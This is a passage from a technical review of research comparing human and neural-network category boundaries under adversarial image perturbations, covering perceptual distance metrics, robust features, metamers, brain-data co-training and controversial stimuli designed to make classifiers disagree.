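The sensitivities from both methods are exact only for infinitesimal changes to an image, and may be completely different at a distance of 20 or 30. Better recordings from the brain won't necessarily fix this. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) reports that even when flexible networks fit responses from the visual areas V1 and V4, the Fisher geometry can depend more on the chosen network than on the neurons.

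### Whether a learned distance is a better ruler

The ℓp norms treat all patterns alike, so two changes of the same size can look very different. Zhao and colleagues gave ten people 40 images perturbed by four methods, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. People picked 84% of the images from a method called AnyAttack and 54% of those from SSA-CWA, but only about 30% from each of the other two. The ℓ2 norm doesn't explain the difference either. On a 224 × 224 image, AnyAttack's average perturbation would have an ℓ2 size of about 22, slightly smaller than SSA-CWA's, which would be about 23.

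A perceptual distance tries to correct for this by comparing a model's responses to two images rather than their pixels:

$$D_{\phi}(x,x') = \|f_{\phi}(x) - f_{\phi}(x')\|_2$$

Researchers adjust the parameters φ until the distances match people's ratings of how distorted images look. Berardino and colleagues trained three such models on the same ratings: a four-layer network with 436,908 parameters, a reweighted VGG16, and a 12-parameter model of the early visual pathway. The last model responds to local differences in brightness and adjusts its sensitivity based on the surrounding brightness and contrast.

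On ratings not used to fit the models, their correlations with people were 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82, respectively. The order reversed for the eigen-distortions. In tests with 19 people, the 12-parameter model predicted their visibility substantially better than either network did. Every model beat the ordinary squared pixel difference on at least one of its two predictions.

A learned distance can describe what people notice better than an ℓp norm, but a good fit to ratings doesn't guarantee that it will. Ratings cover only the kinds of distortion that someone thought to include, and a flexible model can fit those while being badly wrong about other directions. An attacker who used such a distance as a budget would look for those directions. One can instead derive a distance from the statistics of images, without modeling the observer. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure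 of mutual information* cites recent work in which a distance of this kind predicted human perceptual judgments.

Even a perfect measure of how visible an image change is would not show where people begin to see a different category. To measure how far away that boundary is in different directions, researchers would need a distance metric fitted to the categories people report, and none of these studies provides one.

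### Paths between categories

Experimenters can find a boundary reliably if they choose a path that is certain to cross one. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, did this with an image generator that works from text. They blended the generator's internal codes for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in proportions from 70:30 to 30:70 and produced 300 images. People had to answer "duck" or "rabbit", and eight classifiers judged the same images. The psychometric function was

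$$P(\text{rabbit}\mid\alpha) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha-\alpha_0)}}$$

where α is the proportion of rabbit, α₀ is the point at which the two answers are equally likely, and β is the steepness of the change.

People switched labels near the middle of the range. On the same images, the classifiers tended to switch earlier, so they called more of the ambiguous images rabbits, and most of them switched more abruptly than people did. With elephants and rabbits, the human boundary was again nearer the middle than the classifiers' boundaries, though the classifiers' biases were smaller. The middle depends on how the generator represents the two words, so being nearer to it does not make the human boundary more correct.

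People's answers also change more gradually than networks' as images deteriorate. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) compared people with 18 networks on a 16-way task, using 12 families of graded image degradation, and found a smoother decline in people. In both studies, networks usually shift from one answer to another over a smaller part of the path, so a small step can change a network's answer where the same step would only make people less sure.

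Neither study measures distance as the table defines it. The proportion α is not a pixel distance, and the generator produced a new image for each blend instead of altering a photograph. To link the two measures, experimenters would have to fit a psychometric function along the line from a photograph to its perturbed version. Gaziv and colleagues tested many budgets between 0.1 and 50 but ran a separate search for each, so their curves don't follow a single direction either.

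### Differences between observers

A group's curve can be gradual because each person is unsure over a wide range, or because each person switches abruptly but at a different point. In the second case, a single human boundary would be an average that describes few individuals.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, looked for images that divide people. They generated handwritten digits that left a network undecided or made two networks disagree, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. For roughly 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. They counted an image as dividing people if each of the two digits also got at least 10% of the answers. This test is lenient because each image got only about six answers, so a single dissenter was enough.

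The better evidence for stable individual differences is that networks can be tuned to predict a particular person's answers. Tuning them on the whole group's answers raised their accuracy on these images by about 20%, and further tuning on one person's answers added about 5% for that person. This second gain appeared for 241 of the 246 people. Most of what the networks could learn about the boundary was therefore common to everyone, and a smaller part was specific to each person. Wei and colleagues then used the individual networks to design digits that two particular people would read differently, and succeeded significantly more often than chance.

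Studies with photographs also suggest that people differ only modestly. Subramanian and colleagues considered 14 participants enough because the participants' frequency channels were so similar. On the images that Reznik and colleagues designed to divide robust networks, two people chose the same label 81.3% of the time on average, which is about what we would expect if people split nine to one on every image.

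None of this shows whether the directions in which a small perturbation changes a person's answer are the same for everyone, so the 60% success rate that Gaziv and colleagues report is ambiguous. If everyone has the same boundary, the perturbation crossed it for some combinations of photograph and target but not for others. If people's boundaries differ, the same perturbation may have moved a photograph across the boundary for some observers but not for others.

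## Why responses to clean images do not locate the human boundary

Two observers can give the same answer to every clean image and still have category boundaries at very different distances from those images. People's answers to ordinary photographs are easy to collect, and large collections already exist, but they don't fix the boundary's position, so researchers still need to search for perturbations that work on people.

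### Two classifiers that agree on every clean image

Suppose that an image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that its correct label y is either +1 or −1. In a clean image, x₁ equals y and x₂ equals 0.05y, so the only clean images are (1, 0.05) and (−1, −0.05). Classifier A answers with the sign of x₁ and classifier B with the sign of x₂, so both label every clean image correctly. An attacker has to change x₁ by just over 1 to switch A's answer, but only has to change x₂ by just over 0.05 to switch B's.

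More clean images would not help an experimenter tell A from B, because each new one repeats one of the same two points. Nor are A and B the only candidates. A classifier that answers with the sign of x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ also gets both images right for any angle θ from 0° to 90°, and its boundary lies at a distance of

$$r(\theta) = \cos\theta + 0.05\,\sin\theta$$

which covers every value from 0.05 to about 1. Clean labels are compatible with all of them, whether they come from a classifier or a person. A single answer to the altered image (1, −0.05) would separate A from B, because A labels it +1 and B labels it −1. Controversial stimuli, which researchers optimise so that two models disagree about them, work on this principle.

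Responses to clean images set a loose upper limit on a photograph's distance from the human boundary, but no lower limit. If people give two photographs different labels, their answer must change somewhere on the line between them, so at least one photograph is no farther from a boundary than half the distance between the two. Typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, which makes the limit about 65. Gaziv and colleagues changed most answers with perturbations less than half that size.

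The example is extreme because its two features always indicate the same category in clean images. If x₂ had the wrong sign in one clean image out of a thousand, a person's answers to those few images would show which feature they relied on. How much we can learn from clean photographs therefore depends on whether they contain features that predict the category well but that people ignore.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

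Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that standard image collections contain many such features. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

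$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

In the two-number example, the scaled features x₁ and 20x₂ both have a usefulness of 1, which gives standard training no basis for favoring x₁. If an attacker can change each number by 0.1, the usefulness of x₁ falls to 0.9 and that of 20x₂ falls to −1, so 20x₂ then points to the wrong label every time.

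Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain features like x₂. They perturbed each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a new category, then relabelled the image with that category. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled as a cat. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled photographs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after training on the original images and 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the corresponding figures for the relabelled and original training images were 87.9% and 96.6%.

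Ilyas and colleagues chose the new categories at random in that experiment, so faint visible features might have helped the network a little. They therefore ran a stricter version in which every image from one category received the same wrong label. Relying on visible features would then consistently lead the network to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet. The network must have learned from patterns that people don't notice but that do correlate with the categories.

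A network that agrees with people about clean photographs may therefore reach its answers differently. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a "human-centric" phenomenon, because only a human idea of similarity makes one predictive feature better than another. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial robustness, describes the goal in terms of boundaries, where a change that alters a robust classifier's answer should also alter a person's. The labels in a training set don't show which changes would alter a person's answer.

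Researchers dispute how much of adversarial vulnerability these features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are truly useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", perturbations that exploit a blind spot in one network without adding or removing any predictive feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist. The dispute matters little for locating a boundary, because responses to clean images reveal neither fragile features nor blind spots that affect only perturbed images.

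### Wrong in most directions and right on every test

Even a very large sample of clean images may not expose a misplaced boundary. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial problem for which they knew the correct answer for every point. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to say which one.

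Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it by moving points along their own sphere, so that every altered point was still a legitimate clean example. Starting from the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

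They explain how this can happen with a simpler network, whose boundary is an ellipsoid:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

Here the z values are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and the network learns the α values. It classifies every possible point correctly only if each α lies between about 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, the network again made no errors in 20 million tests, but 325 of its 500 α values were outside this range.

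The errors cancel because a random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, which makes the sum depend almost entirely on the average α. Suppose half the values are 0.5 and half are 1.1, so every value is wrong. The sum is about 0.8 for a typical point on the inner sphere, more than ten standard deviations below the boundary at 1, and about 1.35 for a typical point on the outer sphere, safely above the boundary. A tester drawing random points would almost never see a mistake, but an attacker can push the sum above 1 by moving an inner point about 0.36 along the sphere, towards the axes with α = 1.1.

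Clean data can be enough to locate a boundary in favourable conditions. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the simpler network on 50 million points instead of one million, it got all 500 values right. But that network could only represent ellipsoidal boundaries, and the correct boundary was an ellipsoid. Nobody knows the corresponding restriction for human vision. Collecting 50 million answers at the pace of Reznik and colleagues' participants would also take about 83,000 hours.

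Gilmer and colleagues also proved a result that seems to offer a shortcut from error rates to distances. If a classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere is p, then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. With 500 dimensions and 99% accuracy, this comes to 0.10. People also make errors on clean photographs, about 12% in Gaziv and colleagues' task, so it is tempting to put that figure into the formula. However, the proof requires points spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that real data may be closer to a structured surface within the larger space, and judges that the bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Even where it holds,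 it gives only an upper limit.

### What internal responses add

Recording only a label gives an experimenter very little information from each image. Suppose that among the images labelled +1 in the two-number example, x₁ varies between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ varies independently between 0.04 and 0.06. Classifiers A and B still give every image the same label. The signal inside A varies with x₁ and the signal inside B varies with x₂, so an experimenter who could record those signals would soon be able to tell which classifier was which.

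This is the best reason to think that clean data could help. But a feature's influence shows up only if the feature varies among the clean images, and Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for models of neurons.

Mineault and colleagues review attempts to make classifiers more stable by using recordings from animals' visual cortex alongside the usual labels. All the recordings are responses to unperturbed images.

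| Recordings | What the trained networks faced | Accuracy gain over a network without the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse V1 | Random noise | 12.9% to 22.5% |
| 188 neurons in monkey IT | Attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 or 0.002, or an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 or 0.25 | 9.6% to 20.9% |
| 102 neurons in monkey V1, used to design a fixed first stage | Strong projected gradient descent attacks | 18.1% to 37.1% |
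| 458 neurons in monkey V1 | Image distortions | 9.0% |

Only the middle two rows involve adversarial attacks. The ℓ∞ budgets in the IT study are at most about half a step in an 8-bit image file. The biggest gains, from the fixed V1 stage, may be overstated. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to test seven networks of that kind with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, but had to drop them because the networks altered or obscured the gradients that the attacks need. They suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the networks' robustness for the same reason. Mineault and colleagues add that most of these studies chose an easy comparison, since a network presented as robust should be measured against adversarially trained ones.

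Mineault and colleagues ran simulations with a robust network in place of the brain to see what internal responses could contribute under ideal conditions. This teacher was a small network adversarially trained on MNIST-1D, a set of computer-generated one-dimensional signals. Some student networks learned only from the teacher's labels. Others were also trained to reproduce, at each of three layers, the pattern of similarities among the teacher's internal responses to the same clean examples.

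With the smallest training set and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16, students trained on labels alone had a robust accuracy of 45%. Matching the internal responses on clean images raised this to 62%, and adversarial training without matching raised it to 68%, so matching provided about three quarters of the benefit of adversarial training. Doing both improved on adversarial training alone by at most one percentage point. Mineault and colleagues estimate that roughly doubling the computation would give the same gain.

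The students had access to the teacher's noise-free responses at every convolutional layer, which no brain recording offers. In a larger simulation with CIFAR-10 photographs, matching again improved robustness, but the improvement shrank and eventually disappeared as the team added noise to the teacher's responses. Mineault and colleagues suggest first fitting a model to the recordings, then matching to its cleaner predictions. That might remove the noise, but the fitted model could introduce fragile features of its own.

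Ilyas and colleagues had found another way to pass on robustness without attacking the new network. They altered an unrelated photograph until a robust network's internal response to it matched the network's response to, for example, a photograph of a dog, then labelled the altered photograph "dog". A new network that received only ordinary training on such images became fairly robust. But the method requires the robust network's exact responses and its gradients, so it can't copy robustness directly from a person.

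Recordings from people are far noisier than the simulated ones. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) used electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, from ten people viewing 16,540 photographs of objects. They trained versions of ResNet-50 to name each object and to predict the EEG signal at 17 electrodes over the back of the head. Across 24 network designs, those that predicted the EEG better also gained more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 for signals recorded about a tenth of a second after the image appeared.

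The gains were consistent but small, and some of them didn't depend on the content of the recordings, since networks also became somewhat more robust when the team shuffled the EEG data or replaced it with random numbers. The network with the real data did best, so people's responses to clean images seem to have contributed something. But an additional task of almost any kind most likely also discourages a network from relying on its most fragile features.

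### Good predictions from fragile models

A model that predicts human brain responses to new photographs may be a poor substitute for a person when the images are perturbed. McNeal, Deb and Murty (2025), in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, fitted several such models to brain scans of people viewing natural scenes. All of them predicted responses in high-level visual areas to new images with correlations above 0.46. The team then perturbed the images with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, and all the models became unreliable, often changing their predictions dramatically for pictures that looked the same.

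The team expected real brain responses to stay the same, but did not scan anyone viewing the perturbed images. That expectation may be wrong, because a budget of 3/255 on a 224 × 224 image allows an ℓ2 size of up to 4.6, and the monkey recordings described earlier showed effects at a size of 1. The comparison between the models is more reliable. Their sensitivity to perturbations varied more than ten times as much as their accuracy on clean images, so they can't all match the brain's sensitivity, and the clean scans could do little to show which ones don't.

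Selecting for robustness is not a simple solution either. Adversarial training made the models more stable but worse at predicting the scans. Linking each brain response to only a few of the network's features improved stability without making the predictions worse.

Hoak and colleagues tested whether image classifiers that more closely resemble biological vision are generally more robust. They attacked 144 classifiers with AutoAttack and compared their robust accuracy with their scores on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public benchmark library. The neural benchmarks compare a network's internal responses with brain recordings, and the behavioural ones compare its answers with people's. The engineering benchmarks measure performance on tasks such as naming objects in distorted images. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy is explained by the average score in each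 group.

| Benchmarks | Attack budget 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the three relationships was statistically significant at the largest perturbation budget, which is still only a quarter of the usual setting for ImageNet. A network's average resemblance to people on these tests therefore barely predicts how well it withstands an attack.

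Some individual benchmarks tracked robustness better. Networks that were robust at 1/255 tended to respond to texture-like images more like neurons in visual area V2, and to classify by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Their profiles across the benchmarks were also more alike than those of fragile networks. These results suggest that well-chosen clean tests could help identify robust networks. But Hoak and colleagues calculated 315 correlations, enough for some to look strong by chance, and the networks with similar profiles may simply share a training method. A network can also be robust without having the human boundary, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with a provably stable digit classifier.

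In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) measured how large a perturbation had to be to fool a network and where in the image it fell. They attacked 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared each successful perturbation with a map of the regions that people had marked as important for recognising the object, such as an animal's face. More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (rank correlation 0.70), but those perturbations fell less on the regions that mattered to people (rank correlation −0.53). For the most accurate network, which classified 89.6% of clean images correctly, the correlation between the perturbations and the human maps was slightly negative.

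So as networks came to agree more with human labels, their weak points moved away from the parts of the image that people use. The result about perturbation size is less certain than the one about position, because the attack took only three gradient steps at each budget. A longer search might have found smaller perturbations, perhaps much smaller for some networks than for others.

Linsley and colleagues also provide good evidence for the opposing view. They trained 14 networks to name objects by relying on the regions that people had marked in nearly 200,000 clean photographs. Successful attacks on these networks then concentrated on the same regions and had to be larger. A ResNet-50 trained this way withstood perturbations about 60% as large as an adversarially trained one did, and its accuracy on clean images was 14% higher. In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues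 report that adversarial training also made successful attacks larger and moved them closer to the regions people had marked, but lowered accuracy.

People's responses to clean images can therefore improve a network's boundary if the experimenter asks for more than a label. The maps still don't show how far an image is from the human boundary. They show that a monkey's face matters, but not how much, or in what way, it would have to change before people saw a different animal.

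### Answers to corrupted images

Ordinary corruptions, such as blur or heavy noise, change what people report, so data on them might help locate the human boundary. Geirhos, Medina Temme and Rauber (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, report about 83,000 human answers to photographs degraded in twelve ways. People were more accurate than three standard networks under nearly all of them. Networks trained on one kind of distortion consistently beat people on it but did extremely badly on the others.

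That last finding gives a reason not to draw conclusions about adversarial perturbations from corruptions. If stability under one kind of noise doesn't carry over to another, it is unlikely to carry over to a direction that an attacker has chosen for its effect. A corruption experiment estimates the distance t(x,u) along a few families of directions, and the nearest boundary may lie in none of them. As with random noise, people's errors on heavily degraded images may be guesses.

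The 2018 dataset also can't show whether people and networks fail on the same images, because different observers saw different ones. The design of a follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), allows that comparison. It added 85,120 answers on 17 sets of altered images, collected under controlled laboratory conditions from 90 people, who gave more than 900 answers each on average.

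Errors on corrupted images can still show which categories an observer tends to mix up. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) reanalysed the 2018 data for mostly one-way confusions, as when an observer calls many cats dogs but few dogs cats. People showed some imbalance in 71% of category pairs and networks in 54%. The average imbalance in those pairs was 4.2 percentage points for people and 14.1 for networks, which tended to concentrate their answers on a few categories.

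Training on corruptions did not make the networks' errors humanlike. Networks trained on a single distortion (3.0 points) or on a mixture of noises (2.5 points) had weaker imbalances than people, but these still affected only 50% and 58% of pairs, respectively. But part of the human pattern may be due to chance. Caglar and colleagues counted a pair as unbalanced if its two confusion rates differed at all, and the human data contain only about 64 answers per category in each condition, so a difference of 4.2 points amounts to fewer than three answers.

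The comparison of 144 classifiers suggests more directly that these data reveal little about attacks. Many of its behavioural benchmarks measure whether a network makes the same mistakes as people on the altered images from 2021. At the two larger budgets, networks with higher behavioural scores were often less robust.

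## Whether robust networks can stand in for human observers

If a robust network had the same category boundaries as people, experimenters could map those boundaries without human trials. They could use the network's gradients to estimate t(x,u) and r(x) for as many photographs and directions as they liked.

A network could stand in for a person without being an exact copy. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, people withstood perturbations about twice as large as a second robust network did. If that ratio held for every photograph and direction, the experimenter could estimate people's distances by doubling the network's. But the network's boundaries would still need the right shape, so that it puts unfamiliar images in the same categories as people do.

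### Images that a network treats as the same

An adversarial perturbation shows that a network responds to a difference people ignore. A network can also make the opposite error and ignore a difference that matters to people. Researchers test for this with model metamers, which are images that a network represents almost identically to another image but that may look different to a person.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from white noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until a network's responses at a chosen stage matched its responses to a photograph. Responses at every later stage then match too, including the final classification. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should still recognise the object in the new image.

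Groups of about 20 people sorted the images into 16 categories. They easily recognised metamers from the early stages of standard networks, but those from the last stages mostly looked like noise, and people's accuracy was close to chance. Networks trained without labels, or on images with misleading textures, did no better at the last stages. Adversarial training made metamers from the last stages easier to recognise in all five robust networks that the team first tested. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not.

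The team found much the same in hearing, using networks that identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. People listened to the networks' metamers and chose from 793 words. Adversarial training usually made the metamers easier for people to recognise, especially when the team perturbed the output of a simulated inner ear instead of the raw sound wave.

This is good evidence that adversarial training makes networks ignore more of the things people ignore. But people still recognised metamers from the late stages of robust networks less well than natural images or sounds, and more robust networks didn't reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the rank correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

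Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which failed to recognise most of the metamers that people failed to recognise. Much of the mismatch with people therefore comes from peculiarities of individual networks, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities.

### Peripheral vision and the auditory cortex

Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, made similar images and tested where in the visual field people stop noticing the difference from the originals. Twelve people kept their eyes on the centre of the screen while images appeared for 100 milliseconds each. In one task, participants picked the odd one out of three images in the periphery. In the other, they matched an image at the centre to one of two in the periphery.

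People could tell the standard network's images from the originals almost perfectly at every position. With the robust network's images, their performance fell as the images moved outwards and was near chance slightly beyond 30 degrees from the centre of gaze. It fell similarly for texforms, images from a model of peripheral vision that keeps an object's rough layout and scrambles its local texture. Harrington and Deza conclude that robust networks represent objects somewhat as peripheral vision does.

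Some of that similarity was built in, because the researchers had tuned the texforms to be about as distorted as the robust network's images. The standard network's images looked nothing like the originals, so they were easy to spot anywhere in the visual field. Participants also judged whether images matched rather than identifying what they showed. People can see that the robust network's images differ from the originals when they look straight at them, and the boundaries that matter here are those for objects people look at directly.

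Recent work on hearing makes a stronger case for robust networks. In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025), the researchers used a standard and a robust version of a speech-recognition network to predict fMRI responses in the auditory cortex. For natural sounds, the two versions were almost equally accurate, but their predictions were so similar that the data could hardly have favoured either one. The team therefore synthesised a set of sounds for which the predictions would be unrelated. If S_i and R_i are the standard and robust predictions for location i in the cortex, the search minimised

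$$\sum_i \Big( \operatorname{cov}(S_i, R_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\operatorname{var}(S_i) - V_i\big]^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\operatorname{var}(R_i) - V_i\big]^2 \Big)$$

The first term pushes the covariance of the two predictions towards zero. The other two terms keep the predicted responses varied enough to stand out from scanner noise. Their target variance, V_i, is five times the variance for natural sounds.

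The team then scanned six new people. The robust network predicted their responses to the new sounds slightly better than their responses to natural ones, while the standard network's accuracy fell almost to zero. *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026) reports that the robust network was substantially better in every region the team tested.

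McNeal and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks worse at predicting brain responses to natural scenes. Results from hearing research suggest that natural stimuli are a poor way to compare robust and standard networks. But those results leave the robust networks' own errors largely untested, because a search for stimuli on which a robust and a standard network disagree can probably get most of the disagreement from the standard network's fragile features. To find the robust networks' errors, it makes more sense to search for stimuli on which they disagree with each other.

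### Setting networks against each other

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) compares networks as models of human recognition by using images optimised to make two networks disagree. If one network labels an image "3" and another labels it "7", at least one disagrees with people, whatever people answer. The experimenter doesn't have to assume that the correct label has stayed the same, so the objection about pasted objects doesn't apply.

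For networks A and B and categories a and b, they maximised the score

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a \mid x),\; 1 - p_A(b \mid x),\; p_B(b \mid x),\; 1 - p_B(a \mid x)\,\}$$

The score is high only if A is confident that the image shows a and not b, and B is confident of the reverse.

Thirty people rated 720 such images for nine digit classifiers, and 60 people rated images for seven classifiers of small photographs. They judged how likely each category was to be present, so they could reject all of them. Images that two standard networks classified differently usually looked meaningless to people. When one of the pair was a robust network, people tended to agree with it. On the photograph task, the robust networks predicted people's ratings better than the standard ones, but none reached the noise ceiling.

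Reznik and colleagues point out that images on which two robust networks disagreed were often unrecognisable too. Such images are weak evidence about category boundaries, because classifiers learn to tell objects from one another, not to tell objects from meaningless patterns. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures an image generator can produce, which all contain something like an object.

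They used four robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, and ViT-B and Swin-L rely on self-attention. For each pair of networks, they assigned one category to each network, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other, and searched for an image that minimised

$$-\log p_A(a \mid x) - \log p_B(b \mid x)$$

With eight categories, there are 56 ways to assign a different category to each network in a pair. For each assignment in each of the six pairs, the team ran at least eight searches and kept the three most controversial images, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008. Sixty people chose between the two networks' labels without knowing where the labels came from, and rated their confidence.

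| Predictor of a person's answer | Images | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Those designed with that network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Those designed with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | All | 60.7% to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other person | All | 81.3% on average |

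Ambiguous images don't explain the networks' low scores in the first row. When all ten people gave the same answer, the four networks still matched it only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their answers, while the majority answer of the other participants matched about 93%.

### What the chance result shows

The design partly forces the scores toward 50%, so a score near 50% does not show that the networks cannot predict how people classify these images. The two networks paired for each image gave opposite answers, and people could choose only between those two, so every human answer matched exactly one network. The four scores must therefore average about 50%, however well or badly the networks match people overall.

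Reznik and colleagues used a simulation to show that the design did not force every network to score close to 50%. They generated artificial human answers from each network's predictions, adding enough randomness to reproduce the disagreement among real people. Each network then matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers generated from its own predictions on the images designed to target it. If one of the four networks had human boundaries, it would have stood out in the same way with real people, and the other three would have averaged below 40%, but no network stood out.

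The four networks can't all have human boundaries either, because it would then have been hard to find images that people agreed on but the networks didn't. But the first eight searches per assignment produced 991 of the 1,008 images. Whenever people were unanimous about an image, one of the two networks had made a clear error. Such errors are evidently easy to find for every pair.

The search deliberately selected them, so it can't show how often they occur elsewhere. The 17 other networks provide a better estimate. Reznik and colleagues took these from the top of a public robustness leaderboard in February 2025, leaving out any that were closely related to the original four. Their average agreement with a person was 17.3 percentage points above chance, a little more than half the 31.3 points for a second person. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, which was no more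 often than they agreed with people.

Even this comparison favours people. The images exploited the errors of four robust networks, and the other 17 were trained similarly and may share some of them. Nobody searched for images that exploit the errors of individual people. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people may have such weaknesses, which are hard to find because experimenters can't target an individual observer directly. The 14-point gap between 67.3% and 81.3% could therefore be smaller on images chosen without reference to any network.

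The noise tests by Subramanian and colleagues avoid this problem because the researchers chose the frequency bands in advance. In these tests too, the mismatch between networks and people grew with adversarial training.

The 17 networks' robust accuracy (their accuracy under attack) ranged from 42% to 64%, but it did not correlate significantly with human agreement, and neither did their size or clean accuracy. With so few networks, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. A strong one would be surprising, because robustness also did not predict how recognisable a network's metamers were, and Hoak and colleagues found almost no link between robust accuracy and behavioural similarity to people.

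### How a good guide can have the wrong boundary

Robust networks can design perturbations that change most people's answers, yet they often misclassify images that people find easy. A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose that a person and a network each divide images into two categories with a flat boundary, and that the two boundaries cross at an angle θ. If an image lies at a distance r from the person's boundary, a perturbation that heads straight for the network's boundary and continues beyond it will reach the person's boundary after a distance of

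$$\frac{r}{\cos\theta}$$

At an angle of 60°, this is twice the shortest distance. The network is then a useful guide, although its perturbations have to be larger than necessary. But if images are spread evenly in every direction around the place where the boundaries cross, the person and the network disagree on a fraction θ/180° of them, which is one third. A search for disagreement will find only images from that third. The person and the network can still agree on every clean photograph if all the photographs lie in the other two thirds.

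For a standard network, the angle would be close to 90°, so perturbations designed to fool it would move an image almost parallel to the person's boundary and have little effect on what the person reports. Adversarial training would reduce the angle, but not to zero. Nobody can calculate the actual angle from the agreement rates, because real boundaries are curved and the controversial images were not evenly spread.

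Reznik and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatch to the limited reach of adversarial training, which keeps a network's answers stable close to natural photographs but doesn't determine where the boundary should lie farther out. The training uses perturbations with an ℓ2 size of at most 6.1, far below the 30 that changed most people's answers, so most of the human boundaries found in experiments are well outside the region it controls.

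This makes it risky to use a robust network to estimate how far images are from human category boundaries, but the controversial images don't show how large the errors would be. They test which category an image belongs to, but because they came from a generator and weren't made by altering particular photographs, they don't measure a photograph's distance from the boundary. A network could misclassify many of them and still give roughly the right distance from a typical photograph to the nearest human boundary.

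### Closer substitutes

Networks that learn what images in each category look like, as well as how to tell the categories apart, may be better stand-ins. In Golan and colleagues' experiments, a network with a separate model of each digit best predicted people's ratings on the digit task, and one that combined ordinary classification with a model of likely images did best on the photograph task. This kind of training can influence a network's answers even on images very unlike the training photographs. However, the second network predicted ratings of the controversial images no better than the robust networks did, and nobody has shown that the approach produces humanlike category boundaries for ImageNet photographs.

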